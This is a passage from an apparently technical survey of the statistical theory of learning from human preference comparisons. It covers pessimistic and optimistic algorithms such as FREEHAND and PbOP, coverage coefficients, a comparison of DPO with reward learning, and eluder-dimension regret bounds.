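&\le \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_t} D_r(\pi^*) - D_{r^*}(\pi_t) \\
&\le \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_t} D_r(\pi_t) - D_{r^*}(\pi_t) \\
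&\le w_t(\pi_t).
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding up the episodes gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t) \right] \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t(\pi_t).$$

The bound now contains the widths of the policies the learner played and not that of the optimal policy, so no data about the optimal policy is needed in advance. If the learner compares a trajectory from $\pi_t$ with one from the reference, the annotator's answer gives information about $D_{r^*}(\pi_t)$, the quantity whose uncertainty appears in the bound. A policy with a small width adds little regret, while one with a large width may add a lot but also gives the learner useful information. The eluder dimension limits how many times the width can be large.

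This inequality covers only one of the two policies in each episode, but the regret defined earlier counts the shortfall of both. A fixed, mediocre reference policy would add the same regret in every episode, so PbOP, the algorithm in *Human-in-the-loop*, has to choose both policies well. A learner judged only on its final policy can explore more freely. For linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues suggest asking for a comparison of the two responses whose feature difference past comparisons cover least well.

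### Why the learner subtracts a reference

Comparisons determine the reward only up to an added constant, so both derivations use the advantage $D_r$, which subtracts the reference's reward and cancels the constant. Without this subtraction, if the class allows every such constant, the confidence set does too. The lowest possible reward of every policy is then minus infinity, and pessimism can't distinguish between policies.

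Zhu and colleagues give a linear version of the problem. Two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). They differ only in the second feature, so comparing them gives no information about the first weight. Without a reference, the uncertainty about either response's reward grows without bound as the regularisation goes to zero. Using the second response as the reference cancels the first feature, so the uncertainty about the first response's relative reward stays bounded.

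The choice of reference can change the pessimist's decision. In the three-response example, the lowest possible advantages are:

| Reference | A | B | C | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | −1.30 | −0.57 | A |
| B | 0.42 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| C | −4 | −5.30 | 0 | C |

With C as the reference, the pessimistic method makes the same choice as the greedy policy. This follows from the first inequality. If the target is the reference itself, the width is zero, so without further conditions pessimism guarantees only a policy at least as good as the reference, which here is C.

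A good reference is one that the data cover well. Zhan and colleagues recommend the distribution that produced one side of the compared pairs. This choice guarantees a policy at least as good as that source of data. For linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues suggest the feature vector that appears most often in the dataset. In the example, this would be A's feature vector, since A appears in all 102 comparisons.

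### From a formula to a constrained optimisation

For linear rewards, the pessimistic score has a formula. Let $x_\pi$ be the expected feature vector of policy $\pi$ minus that of the reference. Let $\Sigma$ be the average over the dataset of $zz^\top$, where $z$ is the feature difference of a compared pair, plus a small multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix. The confidence set that Zhu and colleagues use is an ellipsoid around the estimated weights $\hat\theta$. Minimising a linear function over an ellipsoid is a standard exercise with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, and the result is the estimated advantage minus a penalty. (Zhu and colleagues also bound the length of the weights. Ignoring that bound can only lower the score.)

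A general class has no feature vector from which to build an ellipsoid. Zhan and colleagues' algorithm FREEHAND instead uses a level set of the likelihood, which contains every reward function whose log-likelihood $\ell(r)$ is within a slack $\zeta$ of the highest. The three-response example uses such a set with $\zeta = 2$.

| | Linear class | General class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence set | $\{\theta : \lVert \theta - \hat\theta \rVert_{\Sigma} \le \beta\}$ | $\{r \in \mathcal{G}_r : \ell(r) \ge \ell(\hat r) - \zeta\}$ |
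| Pessimistic score of $\pi$ | $\langle x_\pi, \hat\theta \rangle - \beta \lVert x_\pi \rVert_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ | $\min_{r \in \mathcal{G}_r} D_r(\pi)$ subject to $\ell(r) \ge \ell(\hat r) - \zeta$ |
| Work for each policy | Solve a system of linear equations | Solve a constrained optimisation problem |

Here $\lVert x \rVert_{\Sigma} = \sqrt{x^\top \Sigma x}$. The penalty $\beta \lVert x_\pi \rVert_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ is large when $\pi$ differs from the reference in a direction where the compared pairs rarely differed. The width of a policy is twice its penalty, so the pessimistic policy loses at most $2\beta\lVert x_{\pi^*} \rVert_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ against the optimal one. With the radius that Zhu and colleagues use, this bound shrinks like $\sqrt{d/N}$ when the data cover the optimal policy. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor across all problems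 with the same degree of coverage.

The level set can be easy to optimise over. In the three-response example, $\log\sigma$ is concave, so the allowed pairs $(x, y)$ form a convex region, and a standard solver can find the worst case. The same is true of any linear class. The level set can also be tighter than the ellipsoid. An ellipsoid centred on the MLE and just large enough to include $y = -0.57$ would let $x$ range from 0.20 to 1.49, while the level set restricts it to between 0.42 and 1.30.

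With a neural network, the reward is a non-linear function of the weights. The weights that satisfy the constraint can form a region of almost any shape, and a solver may stop at a reward function that is far from the worst case. This can undo the benefit of pessimism. Suppose the solver's score for each policy exceeds the true worst case by some error $e(\pi)$. The derivation then gives

$$J(\pi_{\text{tar}}) - J(\hat\pi) \le w(\pi_{\text{tar}}) + e(\hat\pi).$$

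The extra term is the error at the policy the learner chose, and maximising the score favours policies where that error is large. The greedy policy has the same problem, but the error is an optimisation error instead of a statistical one.

One way to try to avoid the optimisation is to extend the ellipsoid to non-linear rewards. Zhu and colleagues do this by replacing features with gradients of the reward with respect to its parameters, but their error bound then contains a term that is proportional to the reward's curvature and doesn't shrink as $N$ grows. They leave removing this term as an open problem.

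### How large the set should be

The slack $\zeta$ has to be large enough for the set to contain $r^*$. For a class of $M$ candidates, a short argument gives a sufficient value. Take any candidate $r$ and divide the probability it assigns to the observed choices by the probability that $r^*$ assigns to them. When the annotators follow $r^*$, this ratio has an expected value of 1. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds $M/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/M$. The probability that any of the $M$ candidates exceeds this level is therefore at most $\delta$. Otherwise, no candidate beats $r^*$ by more than $\log(M/\delta)$ in log-likelihood, so it is enough to set

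$$\zeta = \log(M/\delta).$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, this is 9.9 for a thousand candidates and 16.8 for a million. These values are cautious. In the three-response example, any slack of at least 8 allows every value of $y$ from −4 to 4, so C's two wins would rule out none of them. With a slack of 9.9, the range for $x$ would also include zero, so 70 wins in 100 wouldn't be enough to establish that A is better than B.

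In a large sample, a slack of 2 corresponds to a confidence level of about 95% for one reward difference. With only two comparisons, the level can be lower. If the true $y$ were just below −0.57, C would still win both comparisons 13% of the time, and the confidence set would then exclude the true $y$.

For infinite classes, Zhan and colleagues set

$$\zeta = c \log\left(\mathcal{N}(1/N)/\delta\right),$$

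where $\mathcal{N}(1/N)$ is the bracketing number of the class at scale $1/N$ and $c$ is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. They prove that every reward function left in the set then has a mean squared error in reward differences, over pairs like those in the data, of at most order $\kappa^2 \log(\mathcal{N}(1/N)/\delta)/N$. The learner doesn't need to know $\kappa$ to construct this set. It does need $\kappa$ for the ellipsoid, whose radius $\beta$ is the error bound for linear rewards given earlier, with its regularisation term included.

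In *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that bounds of this kind can't be computed, and so are meaningless, for classes of unknown complexity. They also criticise the coefficient that measures how well the data cover the target policy, because it takes a supremum over the whole class and depends on the unknown true reward. A learner therefore can't calculate it or use it to decide what data to collect.

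The objection to the radius is hard to answer for large neural networks. The only general limit given earlier on the complexity of a 7-billion-parameter reward model was a logarithm of about 78 billion. Suppose annotators make a million comparisons and rewards differ by at most 10. Each comparison can then change the gap in log-likelihood between two reward functions by at most 10, so no gap can exceed 10 million. With a slack of 78 billion, the confidence set would be the entire class, and the data would not rule out any reward function.

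Chen and colleagues propose a bound that uses the number of parameters $d$ in place of a covering number. The bound depends on $\alpha$, the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix like $\Sigma$, built from gradients of the reward differences. If $\alpha$ stays above zero, the error in the parameters shrinks like $\sqrt{d/N}$ even for non-linear rewards, without the curvature term that Zhu and colleagues could not remove. The greedy policy then has a guarantee without pessimism. This doesn't contradict the example of the four responses, because the data there don't cover every direction in parameter space, as a positive $\alpha$ requires.

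A version of the bound calculates $\alpha$ at the learned parameters instead of the true ones, so a learner can compute it. But the conditions are demanding for a large network:

- The matrix is an average of $N$ matrices of rank one, so $\alpha$ is zero unless there are at least as many comparisons as parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model would need at least 7 billion comparisons.
- A constant added to the network's output also makes $\alpha$ zero, because it cancels in every comparison.
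- The theorem for non-linear rewards assumes that the parameters lie in a ball whose permitted radius shrinks as $d$ grows. It also assumes realizability and needs bounds on the reward's derivatives.

The paper's experiment uses a model small enough that the first condition can hold. Chen and colleagues trained a reward model with 84 parameters for the simulated HalfCheetah robot, leaving out the constant in the output layer. After 100 initial comparisons, the model predicted 73.4% of preferences correctly. Another 50 chosen at random raised this to 77.4%, while 50 chosen to increase the smallest eigenvalue raised it to 96.4%. The smallest eigenvalue can therefore be a useful guide to collecting data for a small model, although calculating it requires a lot of computation as the model grows.

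The objection doesn't affect the two inequalities, which require only that $r^*$ belongs to the set, however the learner chose $\zeta$. An engineer can tune $\zeta$. A larger value makes the set more likely to contain $r^*$ but also makes it wider. For a large neural network, however, the theory provides no useful way to check that the chosen value is large enough.

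## What can be guaranteed from a fixed dataset of comparisons?

If the true reward is in the learner's reward class, a pessimistic learner can compete with any target policy that the dataset covers well, although a larger class requires more comparisons. The main theorem of this kind is for FREEHAND, an algorithm by Zhan and colleagues.

### FREEHAND and its theorem

FREEHAND takes $N$ labelled pairs of trajectories, a slack $\zeta$, a reference distribution $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ over trajectories, and the transitions, which it assumes are known. In each pair, the first trajectory comes from a distribution $\mu_0$ and the second from $\mu_1$. The algorithm has three steps:

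1. Find the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat r$ in the class $\mathcal{G}_r$.
2. Keep every reward function $r$ in the class whose log-likelihood satisfies $\ell(r) \ge \ell(\hat r) - \zeta$.
3. Return the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest worst-case advantage over the reference, $\min_r D_r(\pi)$, where the minimum is over the reward functions kept in step 2.

The third step searches over policies that can depend on the whole history of the episode, because the reward can too.

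Suppose that $r^*$ is in the class, that all rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, and that $\zeta$ has the value given earlier. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for a constant $c$ that the theorem doesn't specify,

$$J(\pi_{\text{tar}}) - J(\hat\pi) \le C_{\text{pref}}(\pi_{\text{tar}})\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,\log(\mathcal{N}(1/N)/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$. The bracketing number $\mathcal{N}(1/N)$ measures the size of the reward class, and $\kappa$ measures how much near-certain preferences over the range $r_{\max}$ can increase the loss. The remaining factor, the concentrability coefficient $C_{\text{pref}}$, measures how poorly the data cover the target.

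For example, with a thousand candidate reward functions, $\delta = 0.05$, $C_{\text{pref}} = 4$ and $c = 1$, a loss of at most 0.1 requires about 410,000 comparisons if rewards span a range of 1, and about 360 million if they span a range of 5.

The algorithm doesn't use $C_{\text{pref}}$, so the learner doesn't have to choose a target policy, and the guarantee for $\hat\pi$ holds against every target at once. If the data cover the optimal policy poorly, the most useful guarantee may come from comparing $\hat\pi$ with a slightly worse policy that they cover well.

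### What the coefficient measures

For a candidate reward function $r$, let

$$e_r(\tau_0, \tau_1) = \left[r^*(\tau_0) - r^*(\tau_1)\right] - \left[r(\tau_0) - r(\tau_1)\right]$$

be its error on the difference in reward between two trajectories. The coefficient is

$$C_{\text{pref}}(\pi_{\text{tar}}) = \sup_{r \in \mathcal{G}_r} \frac{D_{r^*}(\pi_{\text{tar}}) - D_r(\pi_{\text{tar}})}{\text{RMS}(e_r)},$$

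or zero if this is negative. The numerator is the amount by which $r$ underestimates the target's advantage over the reference. The denominator is the root mean square of $e_r$ over pairs like those in the dataset, with the first trajectory from $\mu_0$ and the second from $\mu_1$. The coefficient is large if some candidate is accurate on the data but badly underestimates the target.

Suppose the second response in every pair is the reference, A, and the first is B 99% of the time and C 1% of the time. The target always produces C. If the class allows any rewards, a candidate can be right about B and wrong about C, and the coefficient is $1/\sqrt{0.01} = 10$. The required number of comparisons grows with the square of the coefficient, so it is 100 times larger than if the first response were always C. The factor is 100 because only one comparison in a hundred involves C.

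Now suppose that C's advantage over A is half of B's under every candidate reward in the class. Comparisons of B with A then also give information about C, and the coefficient falls to about 0.5. It would stay near 0.5 even if C never appeared in the data. A restrictive class can therefore make up for missing data if it contains the true reward.

In the proof of the theorem, the slack given earlier ensures that, with high probability, the confidence set contains $r^*$ and every reward function in it has a root-mean-square error of at most order $\kappa\sqrt{\log(\mathcal{N}(1/N)/\delta)/N}$ in reward differences on pairs like those in the data. The pessimism inequality then bounds the loss by $D_{r^*}(\pi_{\text{tar}}) - D_r(\pi_{\text{tar}})$, where $r$ is the reward function in the set that is least favourable to the target. This difference is the numerator in the definition of $C_{\text{pref}}$,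 so it is at most $C_{\text{pref}}$ times the root-mean-square error on the data.

The data need to cover only the target policy, not the policy the learner returns. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the same benefit of pessimism when the learner observes rewards directly. Without pessimism, its guarantees require data that cover every policy the learner might choose.

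### Never worse than the data

If the target is the reference, its advantage over the reference is zero under $r^*$ and under every candidate, so the coefficient is zero. The theorem then reduces to $J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\mu_{\text{ref}})$, with no error term, for any number of comparisons.

With $\mu_{\text{ref}} = \mu_1$, this is the earlier guarantee of doing at least as well as one source of the data. It applies only to average reward, so if the source earns 0 half the time and 10 half the time, the learned policy is guaranteed only an average of at least 5. The guarantee also requires the confidence set to contain $r^*$ and the third step to find the exact optimum. In practice the learner would usually estimate the reference's expected reward from the trajectories in the dataset, which adds an error of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/N}$.

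### Coverage of steps and coverage of trajectories

With $\mu_{\text{ref}} = \mu_1$, the coefficient is never larger than $\sqrt{C_{\text{traj}}}$, where

$$C_{\text{traj}} = \max_\tau \frac{d^{\pi_{\text{tar}}}(\tau)}{\mu_0(\tau)}$$

is the largest ratio between the probabilities that the target and the data source give to a trajectory. Ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the learner sees a reward after every step, usually needs only per-step coverage:

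$$C_{\text{step}} = \max_{h, s, a} \frac{d_h^{\pi_{\text{tar}}}(s, a)}{\mu_{0,h}(s, a)}.$$

Here $d_h^{\pi_{\text{tar}}}(s,a)$ and $\mu_{0,h}(s,a)$ are the probabilities that the target and the data source are in state $s$ and take action $a$ at step $h$.

The two measures can be very different. Suppose an episode has 20 steps with two actions at each, the target always takes action $a$, and the data source chooses at random. Then $C_{\text{step}} = 2$, but the target's trajectory has probability $2^{-20}$, so $C_{\text{traj}} = 2^{20}$, or about a million. Zhan and colleagues state the general version, in which $C_{\text{traj}}$ equals $C_{\text{step}}^H$. (The dataset in their proof is more extreme. It never contains one of the target's trajectories, so $C_{\text{traj}}$ is infinite.)

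$C_{\text{traj}}$ is only an upper limit, so learning may not be hard even when it is large. If the reward in this example is a sum of unknown rewards for the 20 steps, $C_{\text{pref}}^2$ is only 10. The learner can work out the value of each action from trajectories that mix them, so the comparisons don't have to include the target's trajectory.

But even additive rewards don't make per-step coverage sufficient in general. Zhan and colleagues prove this with an example in which only the last two actions matter. The dataset contains only the sequences $ab$ and $ba$, equally often in the simplest case. In one world each $a$ earns 1 and each $b$ earns 0, and in the other the rewards are reversed. Both sequences earn 1 in both worlds, so either is equally likely to be preferred in any comparison, and the data can't show which world is real. The best policy plays $aa$ in the first world and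 $bb$ in the second, earning 2 in each case. However large the dataset, any policy falls at least 1 short of the best reward in at least one of the worlds.

Per-step coverage is good here, with $C_{\text{step}} = 2$. A learner given the reward after each step would find the answer after one trajectory. As far as Zhan and colleagues knew, this was the first proof that offline learning is harder from trajectory comparisons than from per-step rewards.

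The dependence on $C_{\text{traj}}$ is provably unavoidable for general rewards. Suppose the target's trajectory makes up a fraction $1/C_{\text{traj}}$ of the data, and its reward is slightly above or below that of every other trajectory. Only comparisons that include this trajectory help determine whether its reward is higher or lower. For large $N$, every method then has a worst-case loss of at least order $\sqrt{(C_{\text{traj}}-1)/N}$. FREEHAND's bound nearly matches this in its dependence on $C_{\text{traj}}$ and $N$, but the lower bound leaves open whether the factor $\kappa$ is necessary.

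### When per-step coverage is enough

The $ab$ and $ba$ example requires a data source that always follows its first action with the opposite one, although the state is the same. A Markov policy, whose action depends only on the current state, could not do this. If it chose each action uniformly at random, it would also produce $aa$ and $bb$, and one comparison in eight would be between these two. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model the better one would win 88% of the time, so a few dozen comparisons would probably be enough to identify the real world.

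*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) proves a general guarantee from per-step coverage under stronger conditions. The reward must be a sum of per-step rewards between 0 and 1, and all trajectories must come from one Markov policy. The learner also needs a complete class of value functions. A class is complete if we can take any function in it as the estimate of future reward, add any candidate reward for the current step, average over the next state, and always get a function in the class.

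Their algorithm fits a per-step reward and a pessimistic value function together, and then shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimated value. Its loss is at most of order

$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{step}}}{N}},$$

up to logarithms and constants that depend on the comparison model. Doubling the length of an episode therefore multiplies the required comparisons by 16, while in the 20-step example it would square $C_{\text{traj}}$. The constants may hide a large cost, however. They depend on the model over total rewards from 0 to $H$, and under Bradley-Terry-Luce such constants usually grow exponentially with the range, as $\kappa$ does.

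The additivity of rewards also matters. Ren and Xie consider tasks in which a trajectory earns 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. Even with $C_{\text{step}} \le 2$ and deterministic transitions, a learner may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories. For 20 steps, by their bound, the learner needs at least 262,144 trajectories before the expected loss can fall below 1/8. The learner in this theorem sees whether each trajectory succeeded. Comparisons can't make the task easier, because such a learner could use the outcomes to simulate the annotator.

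### When the transitions are unknown

A learner controlling a robot must also estimate how the robot's actions change the state. Zhan and colleagues extend FREEHAND to do this. For each step, the extended method also fits a transition model by maximum likelihood and forms a confidence set of all the transition models that fit nearly as well. The learner then chooses the policy with the best worst case over rewards and transitions together. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe this nested optimisation as intractable.

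The guarantee gains a second error term,

$$H r_{\max}\, C_P \sqrt{\frac{c\,\log(H\mathcal{N}_P(1/N)/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $\mathcal{N}_P$ is the largest bracketing number among the transition classes. The coefficient $C_P$ compares a candidate model's errors on the states and actions the target visits with its errors on those in the data. Per-step coverage is enough for this term even when the reward depends on the whole trajectory, because the dataset records each transition separately. The term doesn't contain $\kappa$ either, since the learner observes the transitions directly and doesn't have to infer them from preferences.

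The factor $H r_{\max}$ comes from replacing the true transitions with the estimated ones, one step at a time. Each of these $H$ replacements changes the target's value by at most $r_{\max}$ times the error at that step.

With unknown transitions, the learner can do worse than its data. If the target is the reference, the first error term is still zero but the second is not. When $\mu_{\text{ref}} = \mu_1$, $C_P$ is at most $\sqrt{2}$, so the bound allows a shortfall of order $H r_{\max}/\sqrt{N}$ times the square root of the logarithm.

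### Comparing single actions

Annotators can also compare two actions in the same state. Zhan and colleagues assume that the probability of preferring one action depends on the difference in $Q^*$, the expected total reward from taking an action and then behaving optimally. The learner estimates the advantage of each action, which is $Q^*$ minus the value of the best action in that state, and picks the action with the highest estimate. This method doesn't need a confidence set, a transition model or planning.

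This is a greedy policy, and the previous section showed that greedy policies can fail. It works here because of two further conditions.

The first condition, coverage, requires the comparisons to include the states that the optimal policy visits. In those states, one side of the pairs must include every possible action, so no action can look good merely because annotators rarely saw it. The earlier result of Zhu and colleagues for this kind of feedback needed data covering the whole state space.

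The second condition, called a soft margin, limits how often the best action is only slightly better than another. For some $\alpha_0 > 0$ and $q > 0$, the probability that the optimal policy reaches a state where a given action is worse than the best by less than $\alpha$, but not equal to it, is at most $(\alpha/\alpha_0)^q$. A greedy learner makes a mistake only if its estimation error exceeds the gap between the actions, so it rarely errs if small gaps are rare. The loss shrinks like $N^{-q/(q+2)}$:

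| Margin exponent $q$ | Loss shrinks like | Comparisons needed to halve the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $N^{-1/3}$ | 8 times as many |
| 2 | $N^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as many |
| Infinite (no gap smaller than $\alpha_0$) | $N^{-1}$ | 2 times as many |

Comparing actions can also make $\kappa$ much smaller, because it then depends on the range of advantages instead of total rewards. Suppose an episode has 20 steps, each with a reward of up to 1, but a single mistake never reduces the total reward by more than 1 because the policy can recover. Under Bradley-Terry-Luce, $\kappa$ is then about 5 for comparisons of actions and about 485 million for comparisons of trajectories.

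But the annotator has to judge an action by what an optimal policy would do next. Someone comparing two opening sentences of a proof would have to know which one the best possible prover could finish more successfully. The bound is also proportional to the number of actions, which is a serious limitation for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

### Are the assumptions plausible for language models?

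Per-trajectory coverage is hard to satisfy for long texts. If the target gives every token of some response 1.05 times the probability that the data source does, a response of 100 tokens is about 130 times as likely under the target. At 1,000 tokens, the ratio is above $10^{21}$.

The result of Ren and Xie doesn't help here. When each token is an action, the state contains all the text so far, so the last state and action determine the whole response, and $C_{\text{step}}$ and $C_{\text{traj}}$ are equal. The distinction matters more for robots and games, where many histories can lead to the same state.

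However, some useful targets are easy to cover. Consider a policy that draws 16 responses from the data source and returns the one with the highest true reward. A response must be among the 16 draws to be returned, so its probability under this policy is at most 16 times its probability under the source, and $C_{\text{traj}}$ is at most 16 for text of any length. FREEHAND can compete with this policy, even though the learner never sees the true reward. Coverage is a plausible assumption if the goal is to match the better responses from the source, and much less plausible if the goal is to produce responses that almost never come from it.

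$C_{\text{pref}}$ may be far smaller than these ratios suggest, because a reward model can generalise between responses. But a developer can't calculate it, for the reason given earlier.

Realizability is harder to defend because it requires a single reward function in the class to explain every annotator's choices through the assumed link. The three annotators described earlier, whose combined preferences form a cycle, violate it for every class. When realizability fails, the confidence set may not contain any accurate reward function, and a larger dataset can make this worse by concentrating the set around the best-fitting but inaccurate one.

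### Reward learning or direct policy optimisation?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, and many developers use it instead of fitting a separate reward model. The objective is to maximise expected reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference policy, with a weight $\beta$ called the temperature. The optimal policy for this objective determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt, so a learner can write the likelihood of the comparisons in terms of the policy and maximise that.

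*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches when the reward is linear in $d_R$ features and the policy's log-probability is linear in $d_P$ features, up to a normalising constant. The comparison assumes that both methods solve their optimisation problems exactly.

| | Reward learning, then policy optimisation | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
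| Statistical error | $\sqrt{d_R/N}$ | $d_P/(\beta N)$ |
| Extra error if the best linear reward is wrong by up to $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ | $2\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ | The smaller of $2\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ and a term proportional to $\beta$ |

The penalty also adds to both methods' error by keeping their policies near the reference policy. Reward learning can avoid this by setting $\beta = 0$, but DPO can't, because its statistical error would become infinite. The best choice for DPO is $\beta$ of order $\sqrt{d_P/N}$, which gives an error of the same order. Which method needs fewer comparisons then depends on whether the reward class or the policy class has more features. With 100 reward features and 1,000 policy features, DPO needs about ten times as many comparisons as reward learning for the same error.

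Neither method is pessimistic, so both need better coverage than FREEHAND. Their errors are divided by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the feature differences in the data (plus a small regularisation constant). A single direction that the comparisons rarely test can make this eigenvalue small and so increase the errors, even if the optimal policy doesn't depend on that direction.

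Nika and colleagues conclude that reward learning does better when there are fewer comparisons than parameters, as is usual for language models. But $\sqrt{d_R/N}$ is then above 1, and rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1. Ignoring constants, the bound is larger than the greatest possible loss, so it is weak evidence for either method.

DPO has the advantage when the reward class is wrong, because a smaller $\beta$ reduces the extra error as $N$ grows. This result assumes realizability for policies instead of rewards, meaning that the policy class can represent the best policy for the penalised objective.

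*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) compares DPO with reward learning when the reward class, the policy class or both are misspecified. DPO does at least as well if only the reward class is misspecified, and reward learning does at least as well if only the policy class is. If both are misspecified, either method can do better, although they perform identically when the two classes are equally expressive.

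The same paper finds a difference even when both classes are correct. Suppose the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. DPO's estimation error is at least of order $d/N$, while a reward learner that searches for the best small set of features achieves order $k \log d/N$. Ignoring constants, the second rate is about 14 times smaller when $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$. Searching over sets of features is computationally hard in general, and a more practical method, which penalises the total size of the weights, has a bound of order $\sqrt{k \log d/N}$. For the same $d$ and $k$, again ignoring constants, this bound is below $d/N$ only with fewer than about 14,500 comparisons.

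## What can be guaranteed when the learner chooses what to compare?

A learner that runs its own policies and chooses what the annotators compare needs no coverage assumption, because it can collect trajectories that a fixed dataset might lack. As shown earlier, its regret is at most a sum of widths, where each width is the largest disagreement between functions still in the confidence set. For a general class, the usual way to bound this sum is through the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013 for bandit problems.

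### The eluder dimension

Take a class of functions and some points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ where the learner already has data. For preferences, a point is a pair of trajectories, and a function gives the probability that the first one wins. A new point $x$ is $\alpha$-independent of the earlier points if the class contains two functions $f$ and $f'$ with

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(f(x_i) - f'(x_i)\right)^2} \le \alpha \quad \text{but} \quad |f(x) - f'(x)| > \alpha.$$

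A point $x$ is $\alpha'$-independent of the points before it if two functions in the class nearly agree on those points but differ by more than $\alpha'$ at $x$. The eluder dimension at scale $\alpha$ is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some $\alpha' \ge \alpha$, every point is $\alpha'$-independent of the points before it.

For a small example, suppose each response has a known score $x(\tau)$ between 0 and 1, such as the share of its claims that carry a citation. The class contains the functions

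$$f_\theta(\tau_1, \tau_2) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \theta\left(x(\tau_1) - x(\tau_2)\right),$$

with one unknown number $\theta$ between −1/2 and 1/2. Let $z$ be the difference in score. Two values of $\theta$ that differ by $\Delta$ give probabilities that differ by $\Delta|z|$. A new pair can therefore be $\alpha$-independent only if $|z| > \alpha$ and $z^2$ is larger than the sum of the squares of all earlier differences. Each such pair more than doubles that sum. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the sum starts above 0.01, and $z^2$ can't exceed 1, so the sequence has at most 8 pairs.

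Suppose the probability for every pair is a separate unknown number. Comparing one pair then gives no information about any other, so the eluder dimension is the number of pairs. With 1,000 responses, that number is 499,500, while the one-parameter class still has dimension 8.

*Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (Wang, Salakhutdinov and Yang, 2020) lists known values of the dimension for functions of a state and an action. The dimension is at most $SA$ for a table, of order $d\log(1/\alpha)$ for linear functions of $d$ features, and of order $d^2\log(1/\alpha)$ for quadratic ones.

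### Why the widths add up to so little

Suppose the confidence set consists of all functions whose total squared difference from the current estimate on the past data is at most $\beta$. Then any two functions in the set have a total squared difference of at most $4\beta$ on those data.

A point is wide if the width there was above $\epsilon$ when the learner reached it. Suppose there have been $m$ wide points. Each in turn goes into the first group whose members it is $\epsilon$-independent of, or starts a new group if there is none. If the eluder dimension is $d$, each group has at most $d$ members, so there are at least $m/d$ groups.

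Consider the point that started the last group. Two functions in the confidence set differed by more than $\epsilon$ there, although the point was dependent on each of the other groups. That is possible only if the two functions have a total squared difference above $\epsilon^2$ on each of those groups. Adding up the groups gives $(m/d - 1)\epsilon^2 < 4\beta$, or

$$m < d\left(1 + \frac{4\beta}{\epsilon^2}\right).$$

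So large widths are rare. Applying this bound at every $\epsilon$ and adding up the widths over $T$ points gives, for functions between 0 and 1,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \le \alpha + d + 4\sqrt{\beta d T}.$$

The average width therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$.

### PbOP step by step

Chen and colleagues use this lemma to analyse PbOP (Preference-based Optimistic Planning). The transitions and the preference function are both unknown, but the learner has a class of candidates for each, and each class contains the true one.

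Algorithms for ordinary reinforcement learning usually plan with Bellman updates, which work backwards from the last step. They estimate the value of an action as its observed reward plus the estimated value of the best action in the next state. Wang, Salakhutdinov and Yang fit these values by least squares and add a bonus for uncertainty. PbOP can't plan this way because the learner never sees a reward. Preferences may also depend on the whole trajectory, and then the current state doesn't determine what an action is worth. With a general preference function, a policy has only a probability of beating some other policy, not a value of its own.

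PbOP therefore works with whole policies. In episode $t$ it does the following:

1. It finds the preference function $\hat f_t$ that minimises the squared error $\sum_{i<t}\left(f(\tau_i^1, \tau_i^2) - o_i\right)^2$, where $o_i$ is 1 if the annotator preferred the first trajectory and 0 otherwise.
2. It keeps every function within total squared distance $\beta$ of $\hat f_t$ on the past pairs. The width $w_t(\tau_1, \tau_2)$ is the largest disagreement among these functions.
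3. It estimates the transitions by least squares too, forms a confidence set of transition models, and computes a transition width $b_t(\tau)$ for each trajectory.
4. It keeps every policy that no other policy clearly beats. Policy $\pi$ stays if, for every policy $\pi_0$,
$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat f_t(\tau, \tau_0) + w_t(\tau, \tau_0) + b_t(\tau) + b_t(\tau_0)\right] \ge \tfrac{1}{2},$$
where $\tau$ and $\tau_0$ come from $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ under the estimated transitions.
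5. From the policies that remain, it picks the pair with the largest expected total width $w_t + b_t + b_t$, runs both policies, and asks the annotator to compare the results.

The third step predicts a number, so it needs a numerical function of the next state. Earlier algorithms for ordinary reinforcement learning used the next state's estimated value. PbOP has no such estimate, so for each state and action it uses the function with values between 0 and 1 whose average differs most between plausible models. That difference is the width for the state and action, and $b_t(\tau)$ is the sum of these widths along the trajectory.

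The fourth step adapts the policy set that Pacchiano and colleagues used for tables. The earlier example with three responses shows its effect. A beat B in 70 of 100 comparisons, C beat A in both of their two, and nobody compared B with C. Suppose the class allows any probabilities, and take $\beta = 0.64$ for illustration. The probability that A beats B then lies between 0.62 and 0.78, a width of 0.16. B's estimated chance against A is 0.3, and adding the width gives 0.46, which is below one half, so PbOP discards B. A's estimated chance against C is 0, but the width for that pair is 0.57, which brings the total above one half, so A stays. C also stays.

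PbOP then asks for another comparison of A and C. The pair it knows least about is B and C, with a width of 1, but the answer would be of little use because B is already out. (The theorem needs a much larger $\beta$, above 60 in this example, and would not discard any response yet.)

### The regret bound and its proof

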